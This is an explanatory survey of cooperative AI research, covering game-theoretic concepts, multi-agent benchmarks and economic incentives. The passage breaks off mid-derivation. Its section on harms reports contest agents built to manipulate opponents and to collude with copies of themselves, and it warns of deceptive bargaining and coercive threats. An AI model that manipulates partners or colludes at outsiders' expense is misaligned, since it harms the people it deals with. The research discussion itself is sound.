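# Cooperative Intelligence across Computer Science, Economics, Psychology and Political Science

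## What is cooperative intelligence?

Cooperative intelligence is the ability to achieve cooperation across a wide range of situations and partners. The term comes from research on artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers hope to build machines that are skilled at finding arrangements that leave everyone better off, and at making those arrangements hold, when the people or machines they deal with have partly different interests. Economists, psychologists and political scientists were studying the same problem in humans long before that, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. One small experiment, the public goods game, introduces much of it.

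Four players hold 10 tokens each. Without knowing what the others will do, each decides whether to put her tokens into a common pot or keep them. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. If everyone contributes, the pot grows from 40 to 64 and each player ends with 16. If nobody does, each keeps 10. If three contribute and one holds back, the pot grows from 30 to 48 and each player receives 12, so the contributors end with 12 and the free rider, who kept her 10, ends with 22.

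| Other players who contribute | Her total if she contributes | Her total if she keeps her tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 22 |

In every row, a player ends with 6 more tokens by keeping hers than by contributing them, because each token in the pot returns only 0.4 to the player who gave it. A player who plays once and cares only about her own tokens therefore keeps them, whatever she expects the others to do. If all four players do this, each ends with 10, whereas a lone contributor would end with 4. Game theorists call a set of strategies an equilibrium when, as here, no agent gains by deviating alone.

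An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change could benefit one agent without harming another. This equilibrium is not Pareto-efficient, because all four agents would prefer 16 tokens each to 10. A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do better if all cooperate. This game is a social dilemma only when the multiplier is between 1 and 4. Above 4, agents would get back more than one token for each token they contributed, so even selfish agents would contribute everything. Below 1, contributing would reduce the total number of tokens, so cooperating would make the group worse off.

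Pareto-efficiency rules out waste but does not determine how payoffs are divided. The outcome in which one free rider gets 22 and three contributors get 12 each is also Pareto-efficient, because any change that helped a contributor would leave the free rider with less.

### Common interest, conflict and the ground between

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, set the agenda for AI research on this subject. It sorts situations by how far the agents' interests coincide. In pure common interest, whatever raises one agent's payoff raises the others' too, as when two people try to get a sofa through a door. In pure conflict, as in chess, one side's gain is always the other's loss. Mixed-motive situations cover the wide range in between, where interests partly coincide and partly conflict. The public goods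 game is one of these, because all four players prefer 16 to 10, but each would like to be the one with 22.

Cooperation is impossible only in pure conflict, which is rare among possible games. If two players have two options each, and we consider only how each player ranks the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games. Dafoe and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. With a third player, two of the three almost always have something to gain together, if only at the expense of the third. Dafoe and colleagues believe pure conflict is rare in life as well. This is plausible, but a count of possible games cannot establish it, because the 144 games do not occur equally often in life.

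AI researchers won much of their fame with backgammon, chess, go, two-player poker and StarCraft, all games of pure conflict. To see whether this focus on conflict extended beyond the famous games, Dafoe and colleagues analysed citations. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort papers about multiple agents into common interest, mixed motives and conflicting interest, then looked at how often other papers cited each category. In papers on machine learning and on reinforcement learning (the training of agents by trial, error and numerical reward), around 10–15% of multi-agent citations were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research.

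They rightly call their categories a rough proxy. A keyword shows what a paper mentions, which may differ from the payoffs its agents face, and a paper can mention chess in passing. Work on conflict can also help research on cooperation. Counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm from poker research, later improved results in mixed-motive settings. Machine learning also had a good reason to lean towards conflict. In two-player games of pure conflict, a computer can find the equilibrium efficiently, and playing it guarantees a worst-case result, which makes these games a convenient place to start. Even in machine learning, roughly 85 to 90% of multi-agent citations went to something other than pure conflict. The numbers support the comparative claim that, as of 2020, machine learning leaned towards conflict several times more heavily than neighbouring fields did.

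### Rival definitions

Dafoe and colleagues define a cooperation problem as one where agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so, and "social intelligence" as the ability of groups to cooperate effectively on the problems they face. They give no one-line definition of cooperative intelligence, but they describe a narrow and a general form of it in their account of human history. The narrow form solves a limited class of problems and fails when circumstances change. The general form can handle quarrels between individuals, pollution that crosses borders, and arms control. By this standard, a program that reliably fills the pot when it plays against three copies of itself has shown very little cooperative intelligence.

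Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, define cooperative intelligence as "the ability to achieve cooperation in a wide range of contexts". Their notion of cooperation is narrower than Dafoe and colleagues', since they define it as a group's ability to act together, successfully and voluntarily, towards a common interest even when selfish behaviour is more tempting for individuals. Two drivers who need to settle on the same side of the road have a cooperation problem in Dafoe and colleagues' sense but not in Barfuss and colleagues', because neither driver is tempted to act selfishly. Barfuss and colleagues also list taxes and subsidies from an outside authority among the established ways of sustaining cooperation, but they don't say whether a player who contributes only to escape a fine is cooperating voluntarily.

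Cooperative intelligence can describe an individual or a group. Barfuss and colleagues treat intelligence as mainly a property of a single actor, and coin "collective cooperative intelligence" for the ability of a group of intelligent individuals to improve their common welfare. The distinction matters in the public goods game because no single player, however clever, can secure a payoff of 16 for everyone.

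*Cooperative AI*, a beginner's guide on an online forum, defines cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its own goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and with many other agents. This third definition restores the agent's own interest. A player who contributes among three free riders ends with 4 tokens. She may be generous, but she has not achieved much cooperation, and an agent that behaves this way everywhere is easy to exploit. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds work in the field, refers to the skills required for promoting cooperation, but concedes that researchers have yet to fully conceptualise and define them. This makes the skills hard to measure, a problem the next section discusses.

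All of these definitions start with an agent that has goals and define cooperative intelligence by how well it gets along with others. The law professor Gillian Hadfield thinks this is backwards. In *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, Hadfield (2022) argues that humans would not exist without their evolved capacity to cooperate, so cooperative intelligence is the core of human intelligence rather than an addition to it. She considers its central cognitive skill to be reading the rules that hold a group together and helping to maintain them. In a later talk, *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) describes human societies as organised around shared judgments of what is acceptable, which shape what individuals do.

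In the usual analysis of the game, a player wants tokens, and the question is what could make her contribute. Hadfield's approach would start with a player who wants to know how people in this group treat a common pot and what they think of someone who keeps her tokens. An engineer following the usual analysis adds negotiation to a capable agent, while one following Hadfield would build the agent around its ability to learn and follow a group's norms.

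Dafoe and colleagues also attribute the success of the human species to cooperation. They and Hadfield disagree about where to begin, and in particular about whether to take agents' preferences as given, as Dafoe and colleagues do. Hadfield's evolutionary claim could be entirely right about humans without settling how to build a machine, which has no such ancestry. She makes her criticism from within the field, as her CV (2026) lists her as a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation from 2021 and chair of its board since 2025.

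### Four capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues divide what cooperation requires into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and use small games to show where each is needed.

Suppose two researchers are choosing between topics C and D. The first is happy with either topic as long as they work on it together, while the second strictly prefers C. If the first knows this, she chooses C and both get their best result. If she wrongly expects her colleague to choose D, she chooses D and both do worse. With the payoffs in the paper, she should choose C only if she thinks the chance that her colleague will choose it is above about 52%. So a failure of *understanding* can prevent cooperation even when both sides want the same outcome. Dafoe and colleagues use "understanding" broadly to mean taking proper account of the consequences of actions, of what others will do, and of the beliefs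 and preferences behind others' behavior, including beliefs about beliefs. It need not involve deliberate thought, so a strategy that evolution or training has adapted to its partners also counts.

Knowing all the payoffs is sometimes not enough for agents to cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 1 each if both hunt stag and 0 if they hunt hare, while a hunter who hunts stag alone gets −1.2. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. *Communication* can help the hunters reach the better one. If the first hunter says she will hunt stag and the second believes her, the second does best to hunt stag too, which makes it best for the first to do what she said. This requires common ground, meaning background that lets each hunter interpret the other's signals. Common ground may be hardest to build between humans and machines.

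Talk becomes less effective as interests diverge. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each would most like to drive straight while the other swerves, which gives the driver who goes straight 1.5 and the one who swerves 0.5. If neither swerves, both get 0. A driver can announce that he will not swerve, but the other can pretend not to hear. One remedy is a costly signal, an action too hard to fake. The standard example is a good grade in an arduous course as evidence of ability. Another remedy is *commitment*. If a driver visibly locks his steering wheel, the other can only swerve and get 0.5 or drive straight and get 0.

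Commitment matters most in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is in effect a social dilemma for two players. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator gets −0.5. Both players already have all the relevant information, so communication and better understanding don't help. An unconditional promise to cooperate, even a binding one, hurts the player who makes it, because the other can then defect and get 1.5. A conditional commitment solves the problem. If one player can bind herself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Conditional commitments are hard to make because they bind a person to a pattern of behaviour instead of a single act, and in practice most seem to need the consent of several parties, as contracts do. Separate promises can also combine into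 a joint one. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact in the United States, each member state promises to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states promise the same. Other commitment devices include a reputation that an agent could lose, a trusted third party, and computer hardware that enforces an agreement automatically.

The last of the four capabilities is *institutions*, the social structure that makes the others possible. Institutions are sets of formal or informal rules that govern how agents deal with one another. They range from self-enforcing conventions, such as driving on the right, through norms that people back with approval and disapproval, to courts and constitutions. In game-theoretic terms, an institution either helps agents settle on one equilibrium or changes the game. Making the same two people meet again can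 be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose one of them plays tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating first and then copying the other's previous move. A partner who defects once gains 0.5 in that round. To return to mutual cooperation, she must then accept −0.5 instead of 1 in the next round, a loss of 1.5. Defecting is worthwhile only if she values the next round at less than a third of the present one.

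Better understanding does not always lead to more cooperation in a repeated game. If both players know which round is the last, both will defect in it, because they have no future cooperation to protect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Dafoe and colleagues note that players may keep cooperating if their knowledge of what each other knows is too limited to carry this reasoning back to the start.

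More cooperation does not always mean more welfare for everyone. Firms that fix prices cooperate at their customers' expense. Understanding someone's preferences makes it easier to deceive them as well as to compromise with them, and the ability to make binding commitments makes threats credible as well as promises. Dafoe and colleagues still hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative competence benefit people on the whole. They argue that cooperation by definition helps those who take part, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when both sides make them. The second half of that argument depends on the assumption that the gains are widely shared, and they present the hypothesis as a question for research.

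### Players, planners and principals

Understanding, communication and commitment are mostly skills of a single agent, while institutions belong to a group. This difference corresponds to two perspectives on any cooperation problem, the individual's and the planner's. In the public goods game, an individual player asks how she should act, given what the other three are likely to do. A planner asks which rules would bring the whole group to a good outcome. For example, a fine above 6 on every player who keeps her tokens would make contributing the better choice in every row of the table.

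Researchers who take the individual's perspective work out an agent's best strategy and how others will respond to it. Those who take the planner's perspective, especially with large populations, study what behavior many interacting agents settle into and which small interventions would change it. Planners and individuals each need some of the other's knowledge, because a planner has to understand what individuals want, and an individual may do best by noticing that the group needs a different rule.

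The planner's question also separates cooperative AI from AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals match what humans intend. Alignment typically concerns an AI agent and its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. If alignment succeeds, the two have purely common interests. Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem, because the principal's wishes have priority, and cooperation a "horizontal" problem, because it involves several principals whose preferences all count.

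Solving the first problem does not solve the second. Suppose four people each send an AI agent to play the public goods game for them, and each agent is perfectly aligned, trying only to get as many tokens as possible for its principal. In a single round, all four agents keep their tokens, and each person ends with 10 instead of the 16 they would have had if all the agents had contributed. To get the higher payoff, the agents need some way to commit to contributing, or a rule that covers all four.

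### How the field formed

The label "Cooperative AI" dates from 2020, but researchers in multi-agent systems had already studied interacting agents for decades, and the computer scientist Sarit Kraus argued for attention to mixed motives in 1997. Dafoe and several co-authors circulated a statement of aims in June 2020, and the first workshop was held on 12 December at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Hadfield and DeepMind's Yoram Bachrach gave the welcome (NeurIPS, *Cooperative AI*, 2020). The long paper, in draft since August 2019, came out three days after the workshop.

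Bertino, Doshi-Velez and colleagues reached a similar view at about the same time. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation* (2020), called for a federally funded American research programme drawing on computer science, economics, psychology, linguistics, law and philosophy.

In May 2021 Dafoe, Bachrach, Hadfield and three others took the case to a wider scientific audience with a commentary in *Nature*. They argued that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to a summary by the Cheriton School of Computer Science, *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). Much of the case for a separate field rests on that prediction. They made it before chatbots built on large language models came into general use, and it can be tested on today's systems.

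GovAI, the research centre where Dafoe worked, credits the 2020 paper *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* with the creation of the Cooperative AI Foundation. Macroscopic Ventures made an early commitment of $15 million to the foundation. On 11 June 2026 the foundation announced a further fund of up to $10 million with Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA. The fund has two tiers, with grants of up to $300,000 in one and up to $1 million in the other.

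The horizontal problem also motivates the call, now that it arises with products on the market. In Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), research director Lewis Hammond writes that most current cases still involve teams of agents under a single principal, but that agents from different owners are beginning to meet on shared digital infrastructure, where work on the safety and alignment of individual models will not be enough. The call is for realistic test environments, a science of how networks of agents behave and fail, and ways to monitor whole populations of agents. It also covers stress tests of the protocols for identity, reputation and commitment between agents on different platforms. The 2020 paper had discussed much of this under commitment and institutions.

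## How do computer scientists build and test agents that cooperate?

Computer scientists build cooperating agents in two main ways. The older way is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn together from rewards. More recently, many researchers have started with a language model that can already talk and plan, and have written software around it to manage its memory and decisions. Either kind of agent can do well with the partners its designers had in mind but fail with others, so researchers test agents with unfamiliar partners.

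### How agents learn together

At each step, a learning agent receives an observation, which may reveal only part of the situation. Its policy, usually a neural network, turns what it has observed so far into a probability for each available action, and the agent picks an action according to those probabilities. The environment then changes and gives the agent a numerical reward. After a batch of steps, a learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that brought more reward than expected become more likely. The cycle repeats with the new policy, often for millions of steps. When several agents learn together, each one's reward also depends on what the others do.

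Suppose four agents learn the public goods game this way. Each is rewarded only with its own tokens and contributes half the time at first. On average, 1.5 of an agent's three partners contribute, so it gets 10 tokens when it contributes and 16 when it keeps its own. The algorithm therefore makes all four more likely to keep their tokens. As contributions become rarer, both payoffs fall, but keeping still earns 6 more tokens than contributing, so the agents contribute less and less until none of them contributes. Their average payoff falls from 13 tokens to 10, even though each adjustment improved an agent's reward given what its partners were doing at the time.

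A designer who controls all four agents can prevent this by rewarding each one for the group's total. A contribution costs 10 tokens and returns 16 to the group, so agents trained on the total learn to contribute. This doesn't work when the agents belong to different people who each want more tokens for themselves.

Even agents with a common reward can learn habits that work only with the partners they trained with. Designers often train an agent with copies of itself, called self-play, because copies are always available. Suppose two agents meet in a corridor and score 1 if both keep to their right or both keep to their left, and 0 otherwise. One training run may settle on right and another on left. Both kinds of agent score 1 with their own copies, so training doesn't correct either habit, but an agent from one run scores 0 with an agent from the other. If a person keeps right 70% of the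 time, the agent that learned to keep left scores only 0.3 on average with that person.

Cross-play means pairing agents from separate training runs. A large drop in performance from self-play to cross-play shows that agents depend on private conventions. Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work with a new partner without practicing together first.

### Cooking with strangers

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, measured this problem with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, put onions in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it. They share the reward, so neither has a reason to work against the other. Carroll and colleagues trained some agents in self-play. They also trained a network to imitate recorded human players, and then trained other agents with that network as their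 partner. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with the human imitator, they did significantly worse than the agents trained for it. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

Training an agent with imitation humans requires recordings of people. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent without such recordings. They first trained many self-play agents from different random starting points and kept copies from several stages of training, so that the collection included both clumsy and skilled partners. They then trained a new agent to do well with the whole collection. It scored higher with people than self-play agents or agents trained with imitation humans did, and people preferred it as a partner.

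An agent's speed can also cause problems. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, trained an agent in self-play for 5 million steps, then kept its policy fixed and changed only how fast it acted. In their first study it acted on every frame of the game, and in the second it waited between actions for intervals sampled from human play. Participants recruited online played 20 episodes each, for $3 plus 20 cents per delivered dish. After exclusions, the sample contained 62 pairs of people, as well as 91 people who played with the fast agent and 85 who played with the slowed one.

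Roessling and colleagues divided the average deliveries of human–AI teams by those of the better type of uniform team, either two people or two AI agents. A ratio above 1 would mean that mixed teams delivered more than both types of uniform team. The ratio was 0.13 with the fast agent and 0.75 with the slowed one. Even with the slowed agent, mixed teams delivered less than pairs of people (p = .04) and pairs of agents (p = .03).

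The rise from 0.13 to 0.75 overstates how much the mixed teams improved, because slowing the agent also lowered the standard they had to meet. The AI-only teams slowed down too and lost their lead over human pairs. The standard set by the human pairs may be somewhat high, because people who failed to carry out the task were among those excluded, and exclusions were more common for human pairs (45% of recruits) than in the two mixed groups (10% and 22%).

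The division of labour is better evidence that timing matters. With the fast agent, people did more than their partner at every stage of the cooking. With the slowed agent, the work was shared more evenly, with the agent concentrating on onions and people doing more of the plating and delivery. Roessling and colleagues point out that the agent had trained only with partners acting at its own speed, so it was unfamiliar with slow humans. Training it at many speeds might help more than slowing it down afterwards.

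Language models have learned many human conventions before anyone trains them to cooperate, but this has not been enough to make them coordinate reliably. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast in deliberately simple environments. Both models often failed to coordinate in most of them, and when the models wrote programs to play for them, scores were generally lower in cross-play than in self-play. A hand-crafted aid helped in several environments, but in one called Brittle Bridge it left each agent waiting for the other to step onto the bridge first.

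Another approach is to have the agent estimate what its partner is doing. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that updates its beliefs about a partner's current task and can interrupt its own plan when the evidence contradicts those beliefs. Paired with 12 artificial partners with different preferences, it outperformed the other language-model agents. The paper also measures how often an agent fails to act on accurate information about its partner and carries on with a useless or duplicate action.

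### The Concordia protocol

In Overcooked, the cooks have a common goal. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure cooperation between agents whose interests partly conflict. Concordia is open-source software that simulates social situations in text, somewhat like a tabletop role-playing game. Each agent plays a character with its own memories, personality and social position. The agent reads a description of its surroundings and writes what it wants to do. A "Game Master" that uses a language model then decides what happens and tells the agents what they observe.

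The protocol separates the rules of a situation from the players in it. This idea comes from an earlier contest for reinforcement-learning agents, which *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi and colleagues, 2024) describes. Smith and colleagues call the environment a *substrate*. Formally, it consists of possible states, the observations and actions open to each player, and a function that gives the probability of each next state and set of observations after everyone acts. The substrate contains no rewards, which come in only when the designers decide how to score what happens.

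A *background population* fills the other roles. Its members follow strategies modelled on common human behaviour, such as naive altruism, stubbornness, and cooperating only if others do. The agent under test, called the focal agent, interacts with them in two modes.

- In *visitor* mode, a single focal agent joins a majority of background players. If they already cooperate in some way, it has to recognise their convention and fit in.
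- In *resident* mode, copies of the focal agent form the majority and background players the minority. If the newcomers are cooperative, the test is whether cooperation stays stable. If they are not, it is whether the majority can resist them.

A scenario combines a substrate, a background strategy and a mode. The score is the proportion of the population that plays "jointly cooperative" strategies, which the designers identify in advance. The contest applied this idea less directly, scoring agents by their individual returns on the reasoning that in these environments an agent could do well for itself only by cooperating skilfully. A reward model based on a language model assigned the returns, and the organisers rescaled them so that 0 was the worst possible result in each scenario and 1 was the best.

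Entrants developed their agents on public scenarios in autumn 2024. The organisers tested the agents on 14 held-out scenarios, which had different times, places, numbers of players and background characters. This tested generalisation only to a limited extent, because the new scenarios were variations on the same five environments. Every entry had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so entrants competed only on the software around it.

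The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. These agents scored 0.426 on average. Average scores were poor in most scenarios, but they exceeded half of the possible maximum in several and came close to 90% in one. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Before the contest, the designers had listed the skills each environment should require. The table shows the skills that Smith and colleagues single out as lowering expected scores when an environment requires them, by 10 to 20 percentage points each.

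| Environment | What the players do | Required skills that lowered scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Talk, then play Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt | Persuasion, following conventions, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
| Pub Coordination | Choose a pub with friends who have different favourites, while some pubs close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion |
| Haggling | Bargain over fruit prices among two to four merchants | Negotiation |
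| Labor Collective Action | Decide whether to strike for higher wages or go on earning | Persuasion, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages against raiders, and keep the villagers' support | Negotiation, persuasion |

Smith and colleagues report that some agents had moderate success in the negotiation tasks, and that agents had more trouble when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. This summary is reasonable, but the evidence about particular skills is weaker than it looks, because only Pub Coordination is labelled "coordination" and only Reality Show is labelled "following conventions". If agents did badly in Pub Coordination because of the unexpected closures, for example, it would be hard to tell this apart from poor coordination in the analysis.

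The final round showed how much an agent's rank depends on its partners. The five highest-ranked entries and the baseline played each other. MegaMind had ranked first against the designers' background players, but among these six it ranked last by Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess, and fourth by three other methods. The winner, which had previously ranked fourth by Elo, looked for common ground among the other agents while keeping track of its own expected profit.

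Some participants reported that their agents scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones. They may have built their agents for the public scenarios rather than for cooperation in general. Every agent also used the same small model from 2024, so the low scores are weak evidence of what larger and newer models can do.

### Who decides what counts as cooperation?

The protocol depends on which strategies its designers classify as cooperative. Smith and colleagues decide this in advance so that they don't have to compare one person's welfare with another's, which philosophers and economists have argued about for decades. In the public goods game, for example, a population with three contributors and one free rider has a cooperation score of 0.75, whether the free rider is rich or desperately poor. Researchers can calculate this score without deciding whether 10 more tokens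 would matter more to the free rider than to the others.

Fixing the answers before the contest stops the organisers from deciding afterwards that whatever the winner did was cooperation. It is also harmless in a Stag Hunt, where both hunters do best by hunting stag together.

Other cases are harder to judge, such as four friends who split into two pairs because each pair strongly prefers a different pub. A designer who defines cooperation as going to the same pub would count this as a failure. Whether it is one depends on how much each friend cares about the pub and the company, and finding the best arrangement for the group means weighing one friend's disappointment against another's. The cooperation score leaves out that comparison because the designer has already decided in the rules which outcome counts as cooperation.

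In the strike scenario, the designers' choice also determines whose welfare counts. Smith and colleagues describe a successful strike as "benefiting all", which presumably leaves out the boss who must pay the higher wages. Workers who strike cooperate with each other at the boss's expense, as price-fixing firms do at their customers' expense. Many people would support the workers and oppose the firms, but doing so requires a view about fairness, which they can't get by counting cooperators.

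The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page says that cooperatively intelligent agents promote social welfare, but the contest had no independent measure of welfare. Some entrants complained that the ratings did not always match their intuitive idea of cooperation.

Researchers could partly fix this by reporting every player's result, including the boss's, and checking whether each did better than they would have without an agreement. That would identify mutual gains without comparing one person's welfare with another's. Researchers would still need a way to choose the best of several mutually beneficial agreements, and to decide what to do when someone has to lose.

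### Two programmers, one codebase

Programming tasks avoid much of this difficulty because programmers can write tests that show whether a program does what they want. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks created from 12 open-source code libraries. In each task, two AI agents are each assigned a different feature to add to the same program. The features are compatible but often require changes to the same code. Each agent works in its own copy of the program, sees only its own assignment, and can message the other at any time. The agents succeed if their changes can be merged and the result passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent is also assigned both features.

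Khatua and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, MiniMax-M2 and two Qwen models. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude agents succeeded on only 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent doing the same total work. MiniMax-M2 had a similarly large drop. The Qwen models had a smaller drop, but they also did much worse alone. The average drop across the five models was 30%.

A single agent sees both assignments, so even good partners might do somewhat worse. Results from human pairs suggest that this explains only a small part of the loss. In the later conference version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same coordination constraints, compared with 3 out of 10 for agents. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tested this differently, by having a single agent combine two partial views of a task. Across eleven models, the need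 to combine the views accounted for only a small part of the loss, while coordination between agents accounted for 80–86%.

The CooperBench agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages to each other, and most models had fewer merge conflicts as a result. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of cases when an agent announced a plan in its first turn, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Yet messages did not significantly increase the success rate. The agents could agree on who would edit which lines, but they often failed to agree on what the code should do. In one case, two agents successfully divided up the lines but never discussed the values that their code needed to share.

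Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures to find the causes. In 42% of them, one agent explained what it was doing and the other acted as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in 26% the agents failed to exchange the information they needed. These causes closely match understanding, commitment and communication in Dafoe and colleagues' classification. None of the failures required a conflict of interest, and agents that cannot keep a promise when they have every reason to keep it are unlikely to do better when they could gain by breaking it.

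In a small experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this drop may have occurred simply because more features give more chances to fail. If each agent had succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, about 57% of three-agent groups and 47% of four-agent groups would have succeeded. The actual rates were well below that, although 46 tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

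### Results with stronger models

Later experiments show that pairs can do much better, and improve most when someone organises their work. CooperBench (2026), a follow-up report from May, tested GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark. In the most successful arrangement, a lead agent combined both sets of changes, and the agents shared a task list and a scratchpad. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the tasks, using a system that lets agents propose rules after repeated problems. The software enforces approved rules, for example by blocking a change until another agent has reviewed it.

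| Model | One agent | Two peers | Two agents with added structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Khatua and colleagues) | about 50% | 25% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Du and colleagues) | 55% | 28% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 (CooperBench) | 56% | 51% | 61–62% |

With GPT-5.5, the loss from working as peers shrinks to 5 percentage points. The model may not account for all of the improvement, because these agents also shared a version-control system, while those in the original experiment could only exchange messages. The system also created a new problem in 32% of cases, where the agents copied each other's work and ended up with identical code that lacked one of the features.

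The benefit of structure in the GPT-5.5 experiments came largely from simple shared records. On a sample of about 50 tasks, the organised team succeeded on 31. Without the scratchpad it succeeded on 15, and without the task list on 20. A more detailed protocol made no clear difference. With Claude Opus 4.6, the organised pair succeeded on 28 tasks and the single agent on 26, a difference far too small to show that two agents are better than one. The improvement over ordinary peers, from 13 to 28, is more convincing.

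Du and colleagues also judged 183 of the 652 CooperBench tasks (28%) to be broken and excluded them from their full-benchmark comparison. If they are right, the earlier success rates are probably too low for both single agents and pairs. The gap between the two rates is more reliable than either rate, because single agents and pairs attempted the same tasks.

Other benchmarks suggest that how much a team helps depends on what its members can already do alone. *TeamBench* (2026) gave agents separate roles and compared teams with single agents. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model tested, scored 37.8% in a team and 35.6% alone, while the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 points from teamwork. Two other models, GPT-5.4 Mini and a version of Gemma 4, did worse in teams than alone. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning by teams of embodied agents, average success fell from 48.8% with two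 agents to 43.1% with four. The success rates of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 fell comparatively little, so stronger models may not show the steep decline that Khatua and colleagues saw with larger teams.

### When cooperative skills do harm

Most of these skills can also help an agent exploit its partners. In the Concordia contest, the best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their ability to persuade. An agent can use persuasion to gather support for an alliance or to talk a merchant into a terrible deal. One entry, peace_agent, was built to manipulate opponents by repeating their stated plans back to them in altered form. Another, Secret AIgent, could recognise copies of itself and cooperate with them. This might pass for good teamwork in the contest, but sellers could use the same ability to keep prices high.

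Commitment can also be used both to cooperate and to coerce. A player who can make the conditional promise that solves the Prisoner's Dilemma may also be able to make a conditional threat. Suppose she binds herself to destroy 10 of another player's tokens unless he gives her 6. If he cares only about his tokens, he gives her the 6, and their combined total stays the same. If he had already bound himself never to give in to threats, and she didn't know, she would destroy his 10 tokens.

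More intelligent agents may still exploit others, because exploitation can be the rational choice. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* warns that individually rational behaviour can lead to collusion, deceptive bargaining and escalating conflict. It compares mechanisms that might make cooperation rational for language-model agents.

Researchers who worry about this often aim for *differential progress* in cooperative intelligence, in which the abilities that help agents achieve mutual gains improve faster than those that help them deceive or coerce. A project that improved both equally would not qualify, even though it would increase cooperative skill.

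Better ways to check claims look more promising by this standard than better persuasion, because they mostly help honest agents, whereas persuasion helps honest and dishonest agents alike. Such checks could have helped the agents in CooperBench, which often relied on promises about code they couldn't see. Similarly, a platform for commitments could enforce only agreements that both sides have signed. Two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma would both gain by signing an agreement to cooperate, but the target of a threat would normally have no reason to sign it. Two sellers could still agree on a high price, because the customers who lose are not asked to sign.

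The main objection is that many cooperative skills can't be separated from harmful ones, since understanding what a partner wants helps an agent make threats as well as compromises. If so, researchers can't make that understanding safe in itself, and would have to rely on controlling who has the skill, what defences others have, and which rules limit its use. They would also need to measure harm. For example, a contest like Concordia could report how much each agent takes from naive altruists and how agreements affect people outside them.

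## What does economics say about incentives to cooperate?

Computer scientists mostly try to build agents that are better at cooperating, while economists more often take agents as given and ask what would make cooperation the best choice even for a selfish one. Cooperation can be the best choice if the agents will meet again, or if a contract or other rule changes what each agent gains from its choices. Both ideas come from research on people and firms, and researchers have begun to test them on language models.

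### Meeting again

As the tit-for-tat example showed, whether defecting benefits a player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma depends on how much future payoffs count. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one player defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be what a point in the next round is worth today. It can stand for a player's patience or for the probability that there will be a next round. Suppose the other player follows a strategy known as grim trigger: she cooperates until someone defects, and then defects forever. A player who always cooperates with her gets 2 in every round, which is worth

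2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ).

A player who defects gets 3 once and at most 1 in each later round, which is worth

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ / (1 − δ).

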